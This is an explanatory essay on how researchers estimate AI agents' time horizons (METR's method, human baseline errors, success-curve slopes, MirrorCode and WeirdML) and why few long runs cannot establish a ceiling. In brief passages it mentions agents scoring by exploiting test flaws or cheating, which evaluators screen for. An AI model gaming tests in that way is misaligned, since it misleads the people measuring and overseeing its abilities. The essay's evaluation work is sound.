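# Inferring the limits of AI agents from a few long runs

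## What a time horizon is and why long runs are few

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A common measure of an agent's ability is the length of the tasks it completes, meaning the time a skilled person needs for the same work. Researchers can test agents on hundreds of ten-minute tasks. For tasks that take people days or weeks, they usually have only a few attempts, and people draw large conclusions from them.

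Suppose an agent fails three week-long tasks, and then another agent completes one. The failures don't establish that agents have a limit somewhere below a week, and the success doesn't establish that there was never a limit. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented a new programming benchmark as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. That claim is modest, since one genuine success is enough to support the word "some". Showing that agents can generally do such work, or that they can't, would take far more evidence.

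A run is one agent's attempt at one task, ending when the agent finishes or reaches a time or spending limit. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts success half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve predicts success 80% of the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter because agents fail more often as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define a horizon for every success rate between zero and one in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A ceiling is a task length that someone claims agents cannot exceed, either now or as they improve.

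An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours will fail many five-hour tasks and complete some twenty-hour ones, so one surprising result in either direction is compatible with that horizon.

### Task length, working time and simulated time

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they would take a person. The most common misreading is that it measures how long an agent can keep working on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the reference page of the research nonprofit that introduced the measure, describes agents as typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but the gap can be much wider. The research group Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI help would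 need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of human work, so the agent was about 6 to 49 times as fast. The task's length is the uncertain estimate of 2 to 17 weeks, not the 14 hours the agent took.

Simulated time is also different from the time a person would need to do the work. Imagine a test in which an agent runs a shop for a simulated year and places one order a day. If a person would spend two minutes on each order, the whole year comes to about 12 hours of human work, so it would be wrong to report it as a year-long task. Even 12 hours may be too high, because METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In the shop, stock and cash carry over, so each day depends partly on the ones before. If each simulated day started afresh,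 the right figure would be two minutes.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR tests AI models, mainly to find out whether they have become capable enough to be dangerous. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person cannot raise much. According to Nguyen and Fithian, there are typically about four attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks in the version they studied, METR had no usable timing and used an expert's value instead.

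The agents then get the same tasks. METR combines each model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and manages its steps. It first adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. Each agent attempted each task about eight times in the original paper and six times in later evaluations. A program scores every run, and METR marks it as a pass or a failure using a threshold that reflects what people achieved. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and for runs that ended because the agent used up its allowance of text.

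Finally, METR plots success against task length and fits a curve that starts high for tasks of a few seconds and falls towards zero for long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. Every task in the suite influences the curve, so METR can estimate a horizon even when it has few tasks near that length. But the fewer it has there, the more the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape.

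Through most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, introduced that January (METR, 2026). The short tasks include multiple-choice questions about which file is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to write special graphics-chip code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast. One of the hardest, which takes people about 30 hours, is to repair the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip. No task in the set is longer. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just 5 of these, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

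This was enough for the models of 2024 and most of 2025, but not for the ones after them. To estimate where success falls to one half, METR needs tasks that the agent mostly fails as well as tasks that it mostly passes, and the best agents had begun to pass the hardest ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A quoted horizon of 20 or 30 hours from that suite therefore shows little more than that the agent's horizon is long.

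*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated METR's measurements. The update uses far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Why long runs are scarce

METR has long known that it needed longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's arithmetic one attempt at a 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work, costs at least $8,000. METR's usual four attempts per task would bring that to $32,000, and timing people on a set of 31 such tasks would cost about a million dollars. In AXRP's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, guessed that timing people on the original study's main set of tasks had cost between tens of thousands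 and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kwa and colleagues drew on 2,529 hours of human attempts altogether, slightly less than the time needed for sixteen attempts at a 160-hour task.

Many attempts also fail. Of the 558 baselines that Kwa and colleagues had for their longer tasks, 286 succeeded, so METR paid for roughly two attempts for each usable completion time. There is no reason to expect a better ratio for month-long tasks. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

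Creating suitable tasks may be a bigger obstacle than money. Rein told AXRP that it was, at that point, more expensive and more difficult than timing people on them. A usable task has to be self-contained, clear to somebody who has never seen the project, and scorable by a program that an agent cannot fool. Even short tasks are hard to get right. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, it added 73, threw out 15 and revised another 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or agents could cheat. Work that takes a person months rarely meets these requirements. Most of it requires collaboration, one of the original study's main authors points out in a later note for METR, while a person can do every task in METR's suite alone. The same author admits that the team did the least work it could to get a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing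 people were both so expensive.

Long tasks also make the agents' own runs expensive. Many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task, and their runs last minutes or at most hours, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In MirrorCode, where agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, as The Decoder reports. This limits how many times each task can be run. On its public MirrorCode leaderboard, Epoch AI runs each of 30 tasks three times per model, half of METR's usual number.

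Calendar time is harder to get than computing time. An evaluation on METR's existing suite should take about a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and checks on suspicious runs stretch it to at least one or two weeks. If single runs last weeks, one restart can delay the result by a month. By then, other models may have overtaken the one being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two months after GPT-5.2, the previous leader on METR's chart, and METR estimated its time horizon to be twice as long.

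### Three claims about limits

With so few long runs, people tend to make each one carry whatever conclusion they are interested in. At least three different claims go under the name of a limit:

- This model's horizon today is below some length X.
- Agents of this kind cannot pass X.
- Growth in the horizon is slowing.

None of them implies the others, and they call for different evidence.

The claim that a particular model's 50% horizon is below 40 hours is about its success rate. Testing it requires giving the agent many different tasks of around that length, with a decent scaffold and enough budget, and counting how many it completes. Failures are direct evidence for the claim. The result applies only to that model on that kind of task, because horizons vary enormously by field. According to the METR note, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than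 for software. An agent with a 40-hour horizon in programming could have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour at clicking through ordinary applications.

The claim that agents have a ceiling is much stronger, and failures by today's model are very weak evidence for it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. If someone had given it a hundred eight-hour tasks, it would have failed nearly all of them, and they could have rightly concluded that its horizon was far below eight hours. But if they had concluded that language-model agents could not do a day's work, they would have been wrong within three years, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Even the bottom of that estimate's wide confidence interval was 75 times GPT-4's horizon.

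Better evidence for a ceiling at task length X would be a series of models in which each new one did better on tasks shorter than X but no better on tasks of length X, even with larger budgets and different scaffolds. A proposed cause would also help. Looking for a bend in the growth curve is not a substitute, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. METR warns that if one fits an S-shaped curve to the early part alone, small differences in the data give wildly different levels at which it flattens. Tasks that stop at 30 hours can't show where a ceiling is either. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks should follow the pattern of shorter ones, and difficulty for agents might rise steeply beyond the present range or barely rise at all.

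A single success is stronger evidence against a claimed ceiling on what agents can do than against a claim about one model's time horizon. One honest completion of a month-long task refutes the claim that no agent can complete such a task, but not the claim that agents can't do so reliably. People who announce ceilings seldom make clear which of these claims they mean.

To tell whether growth is slowing, we need horizons for several models released over a period, measured on the same tasks. This is in one way easier than measuring a single model's horizon. Some tasks of a given length are unusually easy or hard for every agent, so an unlucky choice of tasks shifts all the estimates up or down together and has little effect on the growth rate. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say they trust their trend more than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check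 of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar result by allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time of the best agents' horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Still, two models are not enough to establish a slowdown. Suppose the doubling time has been four months and may have lengthened to eight. Over eight months, the horizon would quadruple at the old pace and double at the new one, a difference of a factor of two. METR's error bars for a single model usually extend about that far in each direction. The errors partly cancel when models are compared, but it would take a longer series to be confident. A real slowdown would delay longer horizons but would not imply a ceiling. Going from 16 hours to 160 takes a little over three doublings, which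 is about 13 months at one doubling every four months and 40 months at one a year.

The tasks also have to stay the same, or the older models have to be run on the new tasks. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, on mostly the same models. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. A future change of suite could just as easily lengthen the estimated doubling time, and progress would then appear to slow on a chart that joined old estimates to new ones.

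## Establishing how long a task is when nobody has been timed

To treat a failed run as evidence of a ceiling at 100 hours, we need to know that the task would take a person about 100 hours. Suppose an expert estimates 100 hours and the agent fails. If the task would really take 400 hours, the failure is very weak evidence that agents can't do 100-hour work. If it would really take 25, the agent has trouble with much shorter tasks than the estimate implies. Likewise, completing a "100-hour" task that really takes 25 rules out only ceilings below 25 hours.

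Nobody knows the true length of most long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives this as one reason not to take METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. Estimates of a task's length have to rely on a few timed people, an expert's guess, a language model's guess or the score of a simple program.

### Timing a few people

Timing even one or two qualified people is better than any of the alternatives, but people's times differ a lot. In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how inaccurate its task lengths might be. For tasks that several people had completed, METR compared each person's time with the geometric mean for that task, which it treated as the true length. About 80% of single timed attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the true length. So if one person finishes a task in 40 hours, its true length is probably between 13 and 120 hours.

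Averaging more attempts gives a more precise estimate of a task's length. METR treats the errors as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.78, and averaging divides that by the square root of the number of attempts. With four successful attempts it is 0.39, so 80% of averages should fall within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length. The 40-hour task would then probably take between 24 and 66 hours.

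Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the attempts share. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert doing similar work in an ordinary job, because the people it hires start each task without any background. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. In a limitations note, METR (2026) adds that top engineers, such as those at the AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed. METR also let people use language models on a few machine-learning research tasks, which presumably shortened their times. Using the arithmetic mean instead would make the times about 25% longer.

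A "40-hour task" always means 40 hours for a particular sort of person, with a certain amount of background and certain tools. A ceiling stated in hours depends on those things too, though none of this makes METR's times wrong.

### People who fail

METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. Nearly half of the attempts at its longer tasks failed, so this method can make those tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three people try a task, and one finishes in 6 hours while the other two give up after 10. The method gives a length of 6 hours, but the two who gave up would have needed more than 10 hours, if they could have done it at all, so the typical time is above 10 hours.

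Survival analysis can use the failed attempts. Medical researchers use this branch of statistics when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It treats a failed attempt of 10 hours as evidence that the task takes more than 10 hours. METR accepts that this would lengthen its estimates of how long tasks take, but it dropped the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. For example, somebody who quits after 10 hours to take another job hasn't shown that the task takes longer than that.

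METR believes many of the failed attempts by people were irrelevant, which is a good reason to drop some of them but a weaker reason to drop them all. Some people presumably failed because the task was too long or too hard, and leaving those attempts out makes the task look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures in the November 2026 reanalysis, agents' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, which would raise a 12-hour horizon to 15 to 18 hours. If METR is right that many of the failures were irrelevant, the right correction is probably smaller. Dropping people's failures also complicates comparisons between agents' and people's success rates, because METR counts every failure by an agent.

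METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If it did, its estimates of task length would be too low for the long tasks relative to the short ones. The newest agents' horizons depend most on the long tasks, so these agents would be better than they look, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart suggests. Of the errors the reanalysis considers, only this one might noticeably change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it.

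### An expert's guess

When nobody has completed a task, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. Guessing takes little time, and for a task of several months it may be the only practical option. METR checked the accuracy of these guesses on tasks for which a researcher had written down an estimate before anyone completed them. About 80% of the guesses fell within a factor of 4 of the true length. A guess of 40 hours therefore means something like 10 to 160 hours, or from a little over a day's work to a month's.

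A factor of 4 is not much worse than the factor of 3 for a single timed attempt, but guesses about tasks of several months could easily be further off. METR could check its guesses only on tasks that somebody went on to complete, and no task in its suite takes longer than 30 hours. Experts can also share a bias. If programmers tend to underestimate how long debugging takes, asking five of them instead of one won't correct the error.

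METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the concern that if METR has systematically misjudged the lengths of the longer tasks, most of which have no timings, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Overestimating those lengths would make the first models to complete the tasks seem like a bigger improvement than they were.

The source of the human times can even change what a study finds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, asked whether an agent's risk of failure per minute of human work rises or falls as it progresses through a task. In METR's original data, the results for five leading models were evidence against a constant or falling risk, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

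An error in a task's length matters less when there are more tasks. In a horizon fitted to 228 tasks, most of the random errors cancel. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by only 14%. In a conclusion drawn from one run, the whole factor of 4 remains because there are no other errors to offset it.

### Why the longest tasks on a list are probably overestimates

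When experts guess how long tasks take, the tasks with the highest guesses tend to be there partly because their lengths were overestimated. Suppose experts guess the lengths of 110 tasks, of which 100 really take 8 hours and 10 really take 32, and 80% of the guesses are within a factor of 4 of the true length. If the experts err equally often in both directions, one guess in ten is more than four times too high. About 10 of the 8-hour tasks will then have guesses above 32 hours, and so will about 5 of the 32-hour tasks. So about two thirds of the tasks that appear to take more than 32 hours really take 8.

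Looking only at the tasks an agent completes makes this worse. Suppose an agent completes 60% of the 8-hour tasks and 20% of the 32-hour ones. It will complete about 7 of those 15 tasks, and 6 of the 7 will be 8-hour tasks. Someone who then picks out the agent's longest successes will mostly pick tasks that are shorter than the list says.

METR thinks its time estimates for most of its longest tasks are probably too high for this reason. This raises the 50% horizons of the best agents, because they get credit for 20-hour tasks that really take less time. Estimation errors have the opposite effect on 80% horizons, because some tasks with short estimates really take much longer. When an agent fails a "one-hour" task that really takes four hours, it looks unreliable on one-hour tasks. The 80% horizon depends heavily on such failures, so it comes out too low.

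METR tried two ways of estimating the size of the problem. The simpler was to cap every task at 8 hours, so that a task estimated at 20 hours counted as 8. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. A cut of that size would take Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between 10 and 11. Some models' horizons stayed above 8 hours even though no capped task was longer than that, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks can't be the main reason for the high figures. However, the cap doesn't correct estimates under 8 hours that are too high, such as an estimate of 6 hours for a task that really takes 2.

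The other approach adds more errors to the task lengths to estimate the effect of the existing ones, which can't be removed. METR added random errors of the size it had measured, 200 times at each of several levels, and refitted the curve each time. Horizons rose on average as the errors grew. METR then extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no errors. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. With three other kinds of curve, the corrected 50% horizon was between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

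That agreement makes the correction look more precise than it is, because all four figures depend on the same backward extrapolation. In METR's simulations, adding the same amount of error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR cannot rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%, so the horizon for Opus 4.6 could be between about 5 and 12 hours. The correction hardly changed the 50% horizon for models before Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizons were further from the end of the list.

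Correcting for failed attempts has the opposite effect. It raises the estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes by 28% to 47%, to roughly 10 to 11 hours, which is close to METR's original estimate. This is only a rough calculation, because the two corrections come from different analyses and may overlap. But applying just one of them could give almost any answer between 7 and 18 hours, depending on which one is chosen.

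### A language model's guess

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one, an agent gets sets of 512 points, some forming one of five shapes and the rest noise, and has to train a program to identify the shape. The benchmark's creator couldn't afford to pay people to attempt the problems, so asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores on each problem. The models received the full task description and examples of code with the scores it had earned.

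Based on these predictions, the 50% horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. The method is cheap and can cover any number of tasks. Because the same four models judge every task, a bias that affects all the tasks equally would cancel out when comparing agents.

The lengths themselves are much less reliable. The four models sometimes disagreed by more than a factor of ten. Before looking at their estimates, the benchmark's creator had predicted times for three of the problems, and those predictions were about a third as long as the models' for the lowest score and an eighth as long for the highest. Adjusting for this difference reduced the horizons by a factor of about 3 to 8, which would put Opus 4.6 somewhere between 5 and 13 hours. The doubling time changed far less, to 5.7 months. The adjusted horizons are close to METR's,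 but the creator thinks this is probably a coincidence. The adjustment relies on one person's guesses about three tasks, and nobody knows how long any of the 17 would actually take. A more informative test would be to ask language models to estimate the length of long tasks that people have already completed, and compare the estimates with the real times.

Even an exact human time would be an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for an agent. For GPT-5, the higher scores on WeirdML gave shorter horizons than the lower ones, although a single measure of human time ought to give about the same horizon for both. Part of the difference may be an artefact of the fitting. But a task that needs a clever idea can take a person as long as one that needs a lot of routine code, and agents probably have a much greater advantage on the second kind. On METR's tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty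 for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and then climbs steadily.

### A simple program in place of a person

Some tests produce a score, such as the money an agent makes in a simulated business, that researchers can compare with the score of a simple program that follows fixed rules. AutoVend provides this comparison for Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Such a program costs almost nothing to run and doesn't tire, and its score is a useful minimum standard. If an agent scores lower, it has failed to reach a level that can't require great skill, because a short list of rules is enough to reach it.

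But the program's score isn't measured in hours, so it can't place a ceiling at a task length. At most, the time it takes to write the program gives an upper limit on the task's length. In the imaginary shop from earlier, a simulated year of orders came to about 12 hours of human work. If a programmer could write an ordering rule in three hours that made just as much money, the task would take that programmer at most about three hours, because writing the rule is a way of doing it. Timing a person who does every step by hand can therefore make a repetitive task seem much longer than it is. Beating the program doesn't establish the length either, since a better score might take a person ten more minutes or ten more weeks.

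### MirrorCode and the length of gotree

MirrorCode's evidence for very long tasks depends on human estimates. The agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original any number of times and study the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. According to Epoch AI, each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which are hidden from the agent. A solution must reproduce the original's output exactly on every test. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat in the current set-up, none succeeded.

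The benchmark has 25 programs. Its public leaderboard uses the 15 larger ones, each in two programming languages, which makes 30 tasks. Each model attempts every task three times, for a total of 90 runs. A run can last up to 7 days and use up to 10 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. The original study had no time limit, which allowed one run to last 19 days.

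When Epoch AI launched MirrorCode in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% of tasks solved, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%. No model solved any of the largest tasks, although failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs represent weeks to months of human work, which is too imprecise to infer a limit from those failures. They would suggest a limit of around 160 hours if the easiest program that every model failed takes a person a month, but not if it takes six months.

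The human time for the best-known success is also uncertain. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, the bioinformatics toolkit, in 14 hours for only $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. Paying one person to try it, to narrow that range, would cost between $4,000 and $34,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

The range is wide, but it may not be wide enough. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 6 weeks, and each end is about a factor of 3 away. METR's guesses need a factor of 4 in each direction to be right 80% of the time, which would give a range of about 1.5 to 23 weeks. Even within Epoch AI's own range, the conclusion changes a great deal from one end to the other:

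| | If gotree takes 2 weeks | If gotree takes 17 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work | 80 | 680 |
| Compared with METR's longest earlier task (30 hours) | 2.7 times as long | 23 times as long |
| Refutes a ceiling at one week (40 hours)? | Yes | Yes |
| Refutes a ceiling at one month (160 hours)? | No | Yes |
| Chance of success on the curve for Opus 4.6 | 24% | 8% |

The last row extends METR's curve for the previous model, Opus 4.6, well past the 30 hours where its data end. Before any correction for errors, that model had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Its odds of success fell from 4 to 1 to even over about 3.4 doublings of task length, or by a factor of about 1.5 per doubling. Extending that trend gives odds of about 1 to 3 at 80 hours (two weeks of work), which is 2.7 doublings past 12 hours, and about 1 to 11 at 680 hours (17 weeks), which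 is 5.8 doublings past. A success on gotree would be unremarkable even for the older model if the task takes two weeks, but if it takes 17, a success would be surprising and better evidence that Opus 4.7 was a real advance. The two estimates are about three doublings apart, so if horizons double every four months, the uncertainty about this one task amounts to a year of progress.

A task's length also depends on what counts as one task. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter announcing the benchmark objected that most of the programs are collections of simple, separate functions. Gotree, for example, has more than 40 commands. If a person could rebuild each command independently, then under METR's rule Gotree would count as a task of 2 to 17 hours done 40 times, and rebuilding it would refute no ceiling above 17 hours. The commands aren't fully independent, though, because they all work on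 evolutionary trees and share a good deal of code, and Epoch AI points out that the agent has to devise a structure for the entire program. Still, the longest part that can't be split up is probably shorter than the whole program.

Whether a run counts as a success also depends on the pass mark. The best AI versions of gotree passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command that changes date annotations. Under MirrorCode's own rule, this makes the benchmark's most famous success a failure. Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect, which seems fair, since few employers would reject months of work over one obscure command.

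Epoch AI's main caveat is contamination, since the programs are open source and the models have probably seen the original code in training. Agents rebuilt several programs for which a screening test found no sign of memorisation, and failed to rebuild some for which it did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but doesn't explain most of them, and it expects the ability to carry over to unfamiliar programs. If Opus 4.7 remembered parts of gotree, 2 to 17 weeks is the wrong comparison, because that estimate is for an engineer who has never seen the code. An engineer who had read it would need less time, and nobody has estimated how much less.

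## Choosing between a 50 and an 80 percent success rate

Whether an agent's horizon reaches 40 hours depends on how often the agent has to succeed, even when everyone agrees that a task takes a person 40 hours. METR's two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, come from the same runs and the same curve. Depending on the success rate used, it can be true to say that this agent handles more than a day's work or that it struggles with an afternoon's.

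### The success curve and its slope

METR models an agent's chance p of completing a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope, β (beta), measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is one half whatever the slope. The odds of success, meaning successes per failure, are (h/t)^β. Doubling a task's length therefore halves the odds if β is 1, and divides them by about 1.5 if β is 0.6.

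Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that has no slope to estimate. It assumes a constant hazard: the agent has the same chance of failing in every stretch of work, measured in the time a person would need for it. This treats a long task as a chain of steps, where failing any step fails the task. An agent with an even chance of completing 12 hours of work would have a one in four chance of completing 24 hours and a one in eight chance of completing 36. The formula is p = 2^(−t/h), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. The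 80% horizon is then always log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the three curves give very different results away from the middle:

| | β = 0.6 | β = 1 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 20 seconds | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 71 minutes | 3 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 33% | 23% | 10% |
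| Chance of completing a 120-hour task | 20% | 9% | 0.1% |

If β is 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours completes about a third of week-long tasks and a fifth of tasks that take three working weeks (120 hours). One success on a week-long task is then no reason to think that its 50% horizon is a week. Under a constant hazard, the same agent would have about a one in a thousand chance of completing a 120-hour task, so a success would be strong evidence that its horizon is much longer than 12 hours. The strength of the evidence from one success therefore depends on the slope, which is an extrapolation at these lengths because the tasks behind METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 stop at 30 hours.

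Ord's curve, which assumes a constant hazard, fitted the early data fairly well. It predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be 32% of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about 10%, much further from the prediction. Gus Hamilton later fitted a curve that allows the hazard to change, and found that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Ord accepted this and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

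Zhao shows that a shallow slope is not evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it is well into a task. If the hazard is constant within every task but some tasks are riskier per hour than others, nearly all the successes at long lengths come from the safer tasks, so the overall success rate falls more slowly than it does for any single task. Zhao simulated such data and fitted Hamilton's type of curve to them. The fit gave a shape of 0.53, which would normally indicate a falling hazard, since a constant hazard has a shape of 1. Any METR-type curve with β of 1 or less could have the same explanation.

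### Why the 80% figure is fragile

The 80% horizon depends heavily on how agents perform on very short tasks. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β of 1, the curve predicts that an agent will fail a one-minute task about once in 721 attempts. Real agents fail trivial tasks more often than that. METR's fitting method penalises a curve severely when something it rated as nearly impossible happens, so a few such failures are enough to pull β down, which lowers the 80% horizon. At a β of 0.6, the curve predicts one failure in 53, which is easier to reconcile with the data.

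But the curve has only one slope, so flattening it to fit one-minute tasks also flattens it at one hour and at 100 hours. This lowers the 80% horizon. For a strong model, it also raises the 50% horizon, because a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

METR tested the effect on Opus 4.6 by changing its results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. These new horizons imply a success curve with a slope of about 1. On that curve, the predicted chance of completing a 120-hour task (three working weeks) is about 7%, down from 20% when the failures on short tasks are included.

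In the limitations note for METR, one of the original study's main authors also warns that an agent that gets better at the tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so it can't fit high and low success rates separately. An agent that began to complete some 100-hour tasks could therefore appear less reliable at one-hour tasks, even if it failed no more of them than before.

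METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. One capped success at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would distort the fit less. Another used a curve with much thicker tails, and another averaged the results of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most moved the two figures closer together, cutting recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raising their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also found a mistake in its method, a term that made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it in March 2026 reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

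The 50% horizon is more robust than the 80% horizon, but it still depends on which tasks are included. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

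The method that best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it was a curve with the same slope for every model, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise. If all models do share a slope, each model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and a chart of either gives the same information about progress. An unusually low 80% horizon would then not be evidence that a model's reliability lags behind its ability.

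### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

An agent's 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and its chance of success can differ from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that because of this spread, METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. An 80% horizon could mean the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty, which Moss calls the typical horizon. It could also mean the length at which the agent completes 80% of all tasks, easy and hard together, which Moss calls the marginal horizon. The two can differ greatly.

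For example, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a steep slope of 2. A third of tasks are as hard for it as their length suggests, a third are as hard as tasks eight times as long, and a third are as easy as tasks an eighth as long. At 8 hours, it passes nearly all the easy tasks, half the ordinary ones and almost none of the hard ones. That averages 50%, so the two definitions agree. At 4 hours, it passes 80% of the ordinary tasks, so its typical 80% horizon is 4 hours. But it fails nearly all the hard ones, so its overall success rate is only 62%. The overall rate reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 70 minutes.

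The marginal horizon is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to give an agent the next task. Moss estimated it at 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's published 15 minutes.

The spread in difficulty is real, but the criticism of METR was mostly wrong. METR's staff replied that their curve uses every run at a given length, on hard and easy tasks alike, so the slope already reflects the spread. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR had measured the typical horizon. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry guessed that Moss had counted errors in the human times as differences in difficulty, since a 20-minute task wrongly listed as two hours looks just like a two-hour task that agents find easy.

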